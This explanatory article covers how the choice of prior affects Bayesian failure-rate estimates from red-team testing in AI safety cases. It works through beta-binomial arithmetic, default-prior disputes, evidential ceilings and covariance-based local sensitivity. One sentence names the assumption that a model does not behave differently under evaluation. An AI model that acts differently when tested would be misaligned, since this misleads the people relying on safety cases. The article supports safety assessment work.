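# Prior sensitivity checks for Bayesian failure-rate estimates in AI safety cases

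## How does a Bayesian failure-rate estimate support an AI safety case?

Bayesian statistics combines data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. A prior sensitivity check measures how much the result depends on that prior. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but safety testing of AI systems often yields very little. A developer might run a few hundred tests, see one failure or none, and want to conclude that failures are rare. That conclusion rests partly on the tests and partly on the prior, and whoever acts on it needs to know how much comes from each.

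### Where a number enters a safety case

Conclusions of this kind usually serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The term comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the builders of tall buildings adopted it later, and developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have done so since 2024. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

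Safety cases are now part of international regulation for driverless cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers do this through a documented safety case that an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews.

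Many safety documents never put a number on a claim such as "no unreasonable risk". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one provider's framework for having no quantitative thresholds for its deployment safeguards. Safety case writers can introduce a number by breaking the top claim into smaller claims until a test could settle one of them. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) do this for neural networks in critical systems in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. Their top claim, that the network is sufficiently safe, is supported by a reliability claim that the probability of failure on a random demand is below a required bound. They derive that bound from the requirements of the larger system around the network.

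This arrangement predates AI safety cases. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose shutdown software had a target of at most one failure per thousand demands. The target could be this modest because the reactor had a simpler system without software as a backup. The regulator licensed the reactor on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered an additional statistical test in which the software had to handle all 5,000 simulated emergencies.

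A claim about misuse of an AI assistant takes more steps to support. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that a hypothetical assistant does not raise some class of risk above a threshold T. One supporting claim is that tests of the safeguards give a conservative bound on the risk. In these tests, red-teamers try to get harmful help out of the assistant. Clymer and colleagues record how long each red-teamer needs to get requests fulfilled, then convert that time into risk. In a simpler safety case, the developer could report that *k* of *n* attempts succeeded and claim that the success rate is below some limit. The developer would still have to show that a rate below the limit keeps the risk below T.

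So the failure rate supports one branch of the case. Feakins and colleagues think that work on frontier AI relies too heavily on this branch. They compare it with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test planes not crashing is only one step in showing that the aircraft are safe.

### The beta-binomial model

A trial is one test of the system, such as a red-team attempt or a simulated reactor emergency, scored as failure or no failure. The failure rate, *p*, is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated distribution ends in failure. The distribution must be stated because *p* depends on it as well as on the system. If a chatbot fails on one legal question in fifty and one coding question in five thousand, its overall failure rate depends on the mix of questions it gets. Software engineers call the distribution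 of inputs in actual use the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models, where the profile is the mix of tasks that users bring.

If the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability *p*, the probability of *k* failures in *n* trials is

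$$P(k \mid p) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Once the results are known, *k* and *n* are fixed and only *p* is unknown. The expression, as a function of *p*, is called the likelihood. With no failures, it simplifies to $(1-p)^n$, which is highest at *p* = 0 and decreases as *p* grows.

The usual prior for an unknown probability is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The numbers *a* and *b* are positive, and the assessor chooses them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution for *p* after the trials:

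$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1} \times p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1}.$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the prior, so updating a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior on *k* failures in *n* trials only requires adding *k* to *a* and *n* − *k* to *b*. The posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

The observed failures add to *a* and the observed successes add to *b*, so *a* and *b* act as pseudo-counts, as though the assessor had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. They need not be whole numbers. Their sum measures the strength of the prior belief in units of trials, and the posterior mean is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over every value of *p* from 0 to 1, is Beta(1, 1), equivalent to one pseudo-failure and one pseudo-success.

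*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses the uniform prior in the framework behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. In its example, testers stage the same traffic hazard 1,000 times, and three sensors miss it 0, 1 and 2 times. The posterior mean miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Without the pseudo-failure that the prior adds, the first sensor's estimate would be zero, which 1,000 trials can't justify. If the car brakes whenever at least two of the three sensors detect the hazard, and the sensors fail independently, the combined chance of a miss is about 1.1 in 100,000.

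Evaluators of language models have the same problem when they observe zero failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bar for a proportion, which comes from the central limit theorem, has zero width when a model never fails or always fails. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value 92.5% of the time. For small evaluations, they recommend either the Beta(1, 1) posterior or the Wilson interval, a classical alternative.

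### 300 trials without a failure

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent red-team attempts against an assistant's safeguards and none gets through. In the model, this counts as 300 trials with no failures. The safety claim is that *p* is below 0.01. The claim passes if the posterior confidence, meaning the posterior probability that *p* is below 0.01, is at least 95%.

Under the uniform prior the posterior is Beta(1, 301), with density $301(1-p)^{300}$. The posterior confidence is the area under that curve from 0 to 0.01:

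$$P(p < 0.01) = 1 - 0.99^{301} \approx 0.951.$$

The claim passes by about a tenth of a percentage point. It would still have passed with 298 clean trials, but would have narrowly failed with 297. Most of this confidence comes from the trials, since the uniform prior alone puts only a 1% probability on *p* being below 0.01. One successful attack among the 300 would have lowered posterior confidence to about 80%, and the developer would then have needed 472 trials in all, with no second failure, to get back above 95%.

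The two probabilities here are easy to confuse. The 1% is part of the claim about how the assistant behaves, while the 95.1% is how strongly someone should believe that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the second kind to a weather forecaster's track record, as distinct from the forecast itself. The 95.1% applies only to this claim and depends on this model's assumptions, so the safety case as a whole may deserve much less confidence.

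Classical statistics, which uses no prior, gives almost the same answer as a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 299 prompts for a model with a true harm rate of 1% to have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. The Bayesian figure is 298. Littlewood and Wright found the same gap for the reactor, where 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.001 takes 4,602 failure-free demands by the Bayesian calculation and 4,603 by the classical one. They also prove that under a uniform prior the difference is always exactly one. This agreement does not show that the uniform prior is neutral, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent.

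Littlewood and Wright also object to the form of the claim. An operator can't learn from a high confidence that *p* is below a limit how likely the system is to run for a year without failing, but the same model can be used to calculate this. Under Beta(1, 301), the probability that the next *m* trials are all clean is 301/(301 + *m*), which is 50.1% for another 300 trials. A developer who is 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% should thus expect a second clean run of the same length only about half the time.

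### Assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the scoring is correct and the test inputs are representative of real use. These assumptions were easy to accept at the reactor. Emergencies there are far apart in time, so one does not affect the next. Everyone agreed that they could tell whether the software had responded correctly, and that the simulator's emergencies were statistically typical of real ones.

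Each of these assumptions needs more justification for a language model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend independence when every task starts in a fresh session, but concede that it fails for agents that carry memory between tasks. In red-teaming, it is also unclear what counts as a trial. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert adapts each one to the previous reply. Kaur also examines a disclosure about Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model. Four of 328 prompts drew a response that graders judged more harmful than a reference refusal, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from those figures, although that rate is closer to what users experience.

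Scoring is harder because a language model has no specification that defines failure. A human or another model has to judge whether an answer was harmful, and a stricter judge produces a larger *p* from the same answers.

Kaur argues that a clean test can be misleading if its prompts differ from those users send. If all the harmful behaviour lies in a region of prompts that the test almost never samples and users visit constantly, the test will probably be clean even though the failure rate in use can be close to 1. A safety case therefore has to claim separately that test results carry over to use. Clymer and colleagues state the conditions for this explicitly: the harmful requests in the test must represent those of real misusers, the red-teamers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and the model must not behave differently because it is under evaluation.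 The 95.1% figure assumes all of this, and no choice of prior for *p* will correct it if the test results don't carry over.

### A moved estimate and a reversed conclusion

If a reviewer objects to the uniform prior and replaces it with another, the estimate will almost certainly change. The size of that change is a poor guide to whether the safety conclusion reverses.

NASA's *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* gives a formula for failure probability that starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), or half a pseudo-failure and half a pseudo-success. With the 300 clean trials, this prior halves the posterior mean from 0.33% to 0.17%. Posterior confidence rises to about 98.6%, so the claim still passes. A reviewer slightly more pessimistic than the developer might instead choose Beta(1.1, 1), which adds a tenth of a pseudo-failure to the uniform prior. The posterior mean then rises from 0.33% to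 0.36%, a change few people would report, but posterior confidence falls to about 94% and the claim fails.

The important things are the direction of the change and how close the result already was to the threshold. After 600 trials without a failure, the uniform prior would give 99.8% confidence, and the extra tenth of a pseudo-failure would not change whether the result meets the threshold.

A safety case can also conclude with a decision that weighs the consequences of error, instead of a confidence threshold. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, and has the developer deploy once the odds on the higher rate are low enough given how bad each kind of error would be. If an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the developer needs 915 clean prompts. If the prior odds are ten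 to one in favour of the acceptable rate, 458 are enough, so after 500 clean prompts a developer with this prior would deploy, while one who started with even odds would keep testing.

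## How much can the prior matter when few or no failures are seen?

With a uniform prior, 300 trials without a failure gave 95.1% posterior confidence, which only just passes. The direct way to check how much this result depends on the prior is to refit the model, which means recalculating the posterior from the start under a different prior. Refitting the beta-binomial model takes one line of arithmetic, so it is easy to try several priors.

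### Four priors, one set of trials

The table shows the running example under four priors. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials needed under each prior for the claim to pass at 95%.

| Prior | Prior probability that *p* < 0.01 | Posterior mean of *p* | Posterior confidence | Result | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 6.4% | 0.17% | 98.6% | passes | 191 |
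| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1.0% | 0.33% | 95.1% | passes | 298 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.03% | 0.66% | 80.7% | fails | 470 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 63% | 0.25% | 98.2% | passes | 200 |

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), has a U-shaped density, so it suits someone who expects the system to fail either almost never or almost always. The uniform prior gives every failure rate the same density. Beta(2, 2) peaks at 0.5 and gives little density to rates near 0 and 1, so analysts sometimes use it to keep estimates away from the extremes.

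Beta(1, 99) is the only one of the four priors that expects failures to be rare, with a mean of 1%. It is also the posterior a developer would get from a uniform prior and 98 trials without a failure, perhaps on an earlier version of the assistant. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using an older model's results as the prior for a newer one, in order to rank models with fewer trials. In a safety case, the developer would also have to argue that updating the assistant had not made failures more common.

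Someone with the Jeffreys prior starts only 6.4% confident in the claim but, after the clean trials, is more confident than someone with Beta(1, 99), who started at 63%. This happens because the Jeffreys density rises without bound as *p* approaches zero. The clean trials make high failure rates very unlikely, and much of the remaining probability is on rates very close to zero. The shape of the prior near zero therefore matters more here than how much probability it puts below the limit.

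Under Beta(2, 2) the claim fails because the posterior has 19% of its probability above the 1% limit, even though its mean, 0.66%, is below it. Before any testing, this prior puts 99.97% probability on a failure rate above 1%. A developer could fairly object that nobody who has worked with a safety-trained assistant would be that sure it fails so often, but the same objection applies to the uniform prior, which makes the claim pass and puts 99% probability on the same range.

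### The dispute over "noninformative" priors

Statisticians often call the Jeffreys and uniform priors noninformative, meaning that they are supposed to leave the answer to the data. Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, say that engineers often need a minimally informative prior so that they can defend it easily.

A prior can be flat on one scale and far from flat on another. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) compares three candidate priors. The uniform prior is flat in *p*, and the Jeffreys prior is flat in arcsin(2*p* − 1). The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is flat in the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so it gives about as much weight to rates between 0.1% and 1% as to rates between 1% and 10%. No prior is flat in both *p* and its log-odds, even though someone who knows nothing about one presumably knows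 nothing about the other.

Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, find fault with all three of the same priors. They think the uniform prior's two pseudo-observations are usually a questionable assumption. With the Haldane prior, the posterior is not a proper probability distribution when a count is zero. The Jeffreys prior has an implausible U shape for some of the quantities they study. They choose the uniform prior as the best of the three.

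Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) also favour the uniform prior in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. The rule of three is a classical shortcut that gives 3/*n* as an approximate 95% upper limit on an event's probability after *n* trials with no events. For 300 trials the limit is 0.01, which is why the running example passes so narrowly. Tuyl and colleagues show that, among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one of Zellner's agree with the rule. This agreement supports the uniform prior only if the aim is to match classical practice.

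Even a single paper can treat the same prior both as an opinion about the system and as uninformative. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose Beta(0.5, 0.5) for a test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, because they weakly expect it to refuse a given request almost always or almost never. In an appendix, they call the same prior "non-informative".

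Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters when no events have occurred. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. They use a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior and vary *a* between 0 and 1, a range that includes both the Jeffreys and the uniform priors. The 95% upper limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%. They point out that each of these priors puts half its probability on a risk above 50%, which no radiologist would believe.

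Winkler and colleagues therefore want assessors to base the prior on what they know. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they use that as the prior mean for the new one and assume a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. The fitted prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96), and the upper limit falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. The source of this prior is clearer, but the result depends on it no less. Most of the fall comes from the prior, so a reviewer who doubted that the two agents were comparable would have no reason to accept the 0.11% limit.

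Choosing the most pessimistic prior to avoid an argument over priors can backfire when someone uses the estimate in a further calculation, as Winkler and colleagues warn. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after the same test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives a cautiously high false-positive rate, which makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. With that rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under a prior based on expert advice.

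Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, reviewed the many attempts to define a noninformative prior and assumed that the term has no unique meaning. They note that Jeffreys came to regard such priors as conventions, to be settled by agreement like units of measurement. They think it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. This warning can apply even to 300 trials and one unknown, because a sample with no failures contains much less information about a failure rate than its size suggests.

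### Why more clean trials do not settle the estimate

More data is the usual cure for dependence on the prior. For the estimated failure rate, though, the number of failures matters far more than the number of trials. Taking the logarithm of the posterior mean, $m = (a+k)/(a+b+n)$, and differentiating with respect to *a* gives the relative change in the mean per unit of *a*:

$$\frac{\partial \ln m}{\partial a} = \frac{1}{a+k} - \frac{1}{a+b+n} \approx \frac{1}{a+k}.$$

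The approximation holds when *n* is much larger than *k*, and it does not depend on *n*. In the running example the exact value is 1 − 1/302, or 0.997, so an extra tenth of a pseudo-failure raises the estimate by about 10%, as it would even after a million clean trials. Each clean trial lowers the estimate by nearly the same proportion under every prior, so the ratio between two estimates hardly changes. After 300 trials, the mean under Beta(2, 2) is about four times the mean under the Jeffreys prior. After 1,000 trials, the means have fallen to 0.20% and 0.05%, still a ratio of about four.

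The other parameter, *b*, matters less as trials accumulate, as people expect. The relative change in the posterior mean per unit of *b* is −1/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Beta(1, 99) has 98 more pseudo-successes than the uniform prior, which makes its posterior mean about a quarter lower after 300 trials but only 9% lower after 1,000.

The influence of *a* falls quickly as failures accumulate. If a developer saw 20 failures in 6,000 trials, the posterior mean would be 0.34% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.37% under Beta(2, 2), a difference of about 7%. Unfortunately, the estimate depends most on the prior for the systems that perform best in testing.

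The estimated failure rate also depends heavily on the prior early in testing, before an unreliable system has had time to fail. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes running the same prompts repeatedly on one of Google's small Gemma models. The estimate was close to zero after a few samples, then rose, and stabilized only after a moderate number of repetitions.

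A safety case that uses the estimate itself will also depend on the prior. If an assistant has no failures in 1,000 trials and then faces a million harmful requests like those in the test, the expected number that succeed is about 500 under the Jeffreys prior and about 2,000 under Beta(2, 2).

### Why the conclusion can still become robust

Showing that *p* is below a limit doesn't require a precise estimate of *p*. After 1,000 clean trials, posterior confidence that *p* is below 0.01 is 99.95% under Beta(2, 2) and higher under the other three priors, even though the four estimates of *p* still differ by up to a factor of four.

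What matters is the number of trials relative to the limit. Write *L* for the limit and let *x* = *nL*, the number of failures to expect if *p* were exactly at the limit. When *p* is small, the likelihood of a clean run is close to $e^{-np}$, and the posterior probability that *p* exceeds the limit is approximately

$$e^{-x} \ \text{(uniform)}, \qquad (1+x)\,e^{-x} \ \text{(Beta(2, 2))}.$$

In the running example *x* is 3, and the formulas give 5% and 20%. With 1,000 trials *x* is 10, and they give 0.005% and 0.05%. The ratio between the two probabilities rises from 4 to 11, so the priors disagree more in relative terms. But with 1,000 trials both probabilities are so far below 5% that the disagreement can't affect the result. The extra pseudo-failure contributes the factor 1 + *x*, which grows slowly, while $e^{-x}$ falls exponentially.

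A stricter limit undoes the gain. For the claim that *p* is below 0.001, 1,000 clean trials would make *x* equal to 1, and the uniform prior would give only 63% confidence. Matching the running example would take about 3,000 clean trials, which would give 98.6% confidence under the Jeffreys prior, 95.0% under the uniform prior and 80.1% under Beta(2, 2). But Beta(1, 99) would give 95.5%, down from 98.2%, because its 99 pseudo-successes add much less confidence when the limit is ten times as strict.

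Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. To be 95% confident that a driverless car does no worse takes about 275 million miles without a death, by the classical calculation or with a uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior reduces this to about 176 million, so the choice between two standard default priors changes the required distance by almost 100 million miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues object to default priors because their assumptions can seriously affect the conclusion when there are few or no failures.

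Passing under four priors also doesn't mean passing under all of them. A reviewer who started from Beta(10, 10), which includes ten pseudo-failures, would be only about 57% confident after 1,000 clean trials. The developer could call that prior unreasonable, but that objection would rest on a judgement about priors rather than a test result.

### Prior checks on language model benchmarks

People who evaluate language models have begun to run refits of this kind. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, describe an entry to a competition in which a program predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark, after seeing at most 31 of its results. Their program starts from a beta prior worth two pseudo-observations. If *m* is now the prior mean, and *s* of the *n* results seen so far are successes, its prediction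 is

$$\frac{2}{n+2}\,m + \frac{n}{n+2}\cdot\frac{s}{n}.$$

After 31 results, the prior mean has 2/33 of the weight, or about 6%. Moving it from 0.1 to 0.9 shifts the prediction by 0.8 × 2/33, or about 0.048.

Ergun and colleagues tested the effect of the prior mean by replaying the same results from 79 system-benchmark pairs under prior means from 0.1 to 0.9. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always guessing 0.5 scores 0.25. After 31 results, the scores under all these priors were between 0.1742 and 0.1751. The strength of the prior mattered more, with a score of 0.192 when the prior was worth 32 pseudo-observations instead of two.

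A shift of 0.048 is small for public benchmarks, where success rates average about 0.51 and few decisions depend on whether a model scores 51% or 56%. But the same shift is nearly five times the limit in the running example. Suppose the 31 results were safety trials with no failures, and *m* were the prior mean failure rate. The second term of the formula would then be zero, and the whole estimate would come from the term containing *m*. A prior mean of 0.1 would give an estimate of 0.6%, and 0.9 would give 5.5%. The estimates differ by a factor of nine even though the prior has only 6% of the weight.

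After 300 trials without a failure, the gap narrows to half a percentage point, which is still half the limit. Posterior confidence is then 99.6% with the lower prior mean and 84.1% with the higher one, so the claim passes only with the lower prior mean. Ergun and colleagues are right that their predictions are robust to the prior mean, but that robustness does not extend to claims about rare failures.

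Kher and colleagues face this problem when estimating how many prompts in a benchmark a system handles reliably. They give each prompt its own success rate and its own beta prior. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis under five priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), with very few responses per prompt. They measure the average error in the estimated number of reliable prompts under each prior and report the gap between the largest and smallest of these averages.

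On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, the gap was about 3 of 27 questions with a budget of five responses per question. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the gap was between 60 and 70 of 100 prompts. A JailbreakBench prompt counts as reliable if the model, GPT-4o mini, refuses it more than 95% of the time. By a direct count over all the stored responses, 95 prompts met this standard.

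The arithmetic for a single prompt explains most of the gap. If the model refuses a request five times out of five, the probability that its refusal rate is above 95% is 26% under the uniform prior and 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). Nearly all the prompts have this five-out-of-five record, so the estimated total changes by about 60. Kher and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether choosing prompts adaptively makes the estimates more dependent on the prior, and they conclude that it generally does not. They attribute the large gap on JailbreakBench to how close each prior starts to the right answer. That explanation is reasonable, but someone assessing safety from five responses per prompt would not know the right answer.

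The optimistic prior gave the more accurate estimate in this test because the model refused nearly all the requests. The same prior would give an equally low failure-rate estimate for a worse model that had not yet failed. In the running example, the claim would pass under a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior after about 60 trials without a failure.

### The evidential ceiling

Refits show how far the answer moves when the prior changes. Kaur approaches the problem from the other side and calculates how far the test results can move anyone's belief. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, one of elevated risk and one of acceptable risk, within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result possible is no failures at all. The ceiling on reassurance is therefore set by the likelihood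 ratio of a clean result, which is the probability of that result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n,$$

where $p_u$ is the elevated failure rate and $p_s$ the acceptable one.

Kaur's main example compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. If none of the prompts produces a harmful response, which is the best possible result, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Someone who initially gave the higher rate a 50% probability would lower it to 44%. Someone who began at 90% would end at 87%, and someone who began at 10% would end at 8%, so the three would still disagree almost as much as before.

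The size of the ceiling depends on which two rates are compared. Comparing 0.1% with a rate lower than 0.05% doesn't help much, because the ratio would still be 0.59 even if the acceptable model never failed. Comparing higher rates makes a much bigger difference. Between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts divide the odds on the higher rate by almost 14, and the running example's 300 trials divide them by 4.5. A benchmark large enough to settle a disagreement about common failures can therefore have little effect on one about rare failures.

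Larger benchmarks help only up to a point. Kaur calculates that 100,000 independent trials with no failures cannot halve the odds that a system has the elevated harm rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half of it. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Red-teaming that adapts to the model can do better, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much the results differ between safe and unsafe models. Kaur illustrates this with a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% harm rate. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence. A developer can measure the success rate on unsafe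 models by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate.

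## What does a local sensitivity measure calculate?

Refitting the beta-binomial model is quick, but bigger models can take much longer. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, in *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes*, needed 15 minutes of simulation to fit one model of small-loan programmes, and each further prior would have taken about as long. Many analysts therefore try only a few alternatives. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, warn that this can easily miss other plausible priors that would give quite different results.

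A local sensitivity measure avoids the refits by calculating a slope, the rate at which a posterior result changes as the prior starts to move away from the analyst's choice. Global sensitivity, by contrast, is the full range of the result over a stated set of priors. Odnoblyudova and colleagues describe local measures as well studied and often quick to compute, but less intuitive and applicable only to small changes in the prior.

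### The covariance identity

Suppose the prior density $\pi_\alpha(p)$ depends on a number α, such as the *a* in Beta(*a*, *b*). Let *g*(*p*) be a function whose posterior average is the result of interest. For posterior confidence, *g*(*p*) is 1 when *p* is below the limit and 0 otherwise, since the average of such a function is a probability. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, define the local sensitivity at the chosen value α₀ as the derivative

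$$S = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,E_\alpha[g(p)]\right|_{\alpha_0},$$

where $E_\alpha$ is the average over the posterior. For a small change in the prior, the result moves by about *S*(α − α₀).

This derivative turns out to be a covariance, which takes only a few steps to show. By Bayes' rule, with $\mathcal{L}(p)$ for the likelihood,

$$E_\alpha[g] = \frac{\int g(p)\,\mathcal{L}(p)\,\pi_\alpha(p)\,dp}{\int \mathcal{L}(p)\,\pi_\alpha(p)\,dp}.$$

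Only the prior depends on α, and its derivative equals the prior times the derivative of its logarithm. Write $s(p) = \partial \ln \pi_\alpha(p)/\partial\alpha$. Differentiating the top of the fraction multiplies its integrand by *s*(*p*), and the same happens at the bottom. The quotient rule then gives

$$S = E[g\,s] - E[g]\,E[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(g, s),$$

with all the averages taken over the original posterior. The only technical condition is that differentiation and integration can change places. Giordano and colleagues note that versions of this identity have appeared many times since the 1980s.

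The function *s*(*p*) is the proportional change in the prior density at each failure rate. If the prior gains density mainly at failure rates above the limit, then *s* is high where *g* is 0, the covariance in the identity is negative, and posterior confidence falls. Changes at failure rates that the trials have made very improbable contribute almost nothing, because the posterior gives those rates almost no weight.

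### Why one fit is enough

Analysts usually fit larger Bayesian models by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation method that produces a long list of values drawn from the posterior. The covariance can be estimated from that list. For *N* draws $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the estimate is

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g(p_i)\,s(p_i) - \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g(p_i)\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s(p_i)\right).$$

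The analyst only has to evaluate *s* at the existing draws. Any term in the log prior that doesn't depend on *p* is a constant, so it has zero covariance and drops out. This means the analyst doesn't need the prior's normalizing constant. Giordano and colleagues also prove that this estimate matches the one from another common approach, importance sampling, in which the analyst reweights the old draws to imitate the new prior and differentiates the weights.

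The same reasoning works for other changes to a model. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (Di Noia, Ruggeri and Mira, 2025) derives a covariance of this kind for distortions of both the prior and the likelihood. *poscosea* (2026) uses such a covariance to estimate the effect of leaving out a single observation, and its estimates correlate strongly with the results of refitting the model without that observation.

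The shortcut can't be used directly with some fitting methods. Mean-field variational Bayes replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that treats the unknowns as independent. The covariance between two unknowns is then zero by construction, and an analyst who used it directly would conclude that the prior for one cannot affect the estimate of the other. Giordano and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating the approximation itself. They applied the method to a regression model of a large industry data set and found that one posterior mean would shift by about 0.39 posterior standard deviations for each unit change in one prior parameter, which was more than they had expected with so much data.

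### The effect of a pseudo-failure

In the running example, the prior is uniform and the posterior is Beta(1, 301). The logarithm of the beta prior density is

$$(a-1)\ln p + (b-1)\ln(1-p) - \ln B(a,b),$$

where the last term is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With *b* fixed, the derivative with respect to *a* is ln *p* plus something that doesn't depend on *p*. The local sensitivity to *a* is therefore the posterior covariance of ln *p* with the indicator that *p* is below 0.01.

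For an indicator, a covariance reduces to a comparison of two averages. Under this posterior, ln *p* averages −6.38 when *p* is below the limit and −4.35 when it is above. The covariance is the difference between these averages times the probabilities of the two cases:

$$0.951 \times 0.0486 \times (-6.38 + 4.35) \approx -0.094.$$

Posterior confidence falls at a rate of 0.094, or 9.4 percentage points, per unit increase in *a*. An extra tenth of a pseudo-failure should therefore lower it from 95.1% to about 94.2%, consistent with the earlier refit under Beta(1.1, 1). The claim passes by 0.14 percentage points, so adding about 0.015 of a pseudo-failure would make it fail. An analyst with 10,000 independent posterior draws could estimate the derivative with a standard error of about 0.004 without refitting the model.

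The sensitivity to *b* is much smaller. With *a* = 1, posterior confidence is exactly $1 - 0.99^{300+b}$, and its derivative at *b* = 1 is +0.0005. At that rate, about 190 pseudo-successes would offset one pseudo-failure. An analyst who checked only *b* could easily conclude that the prior hardly matters.

Other definitions can give the same derivative. Di Noia and colleagues distort a prior by applying a function to its cumulative probabilities. The uniform prior's cumulative probability at *p* is *p*, and raising it to the power *a* gives Beta(*a*, 1). A power distortion of the uniform prior therefore also gives a derivative of −0.094.

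### Contamination changes the shape of the prior

Changing *a* and *b* only ever produces another beta distribution. A reviewer's doubt may have a different shape, such as a suspicion that some overlooked weakness puts the failure rate slightly above the limit. Contamination can represent such a doubt. It replaces a small share ε of the prior's probability with another distribution, *q*:

$$\pi_\varepsilon(p) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(p) + \varepsilon\,q(p).$$

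This is linear contamination, so called because it takes a weighted average of the two densities.

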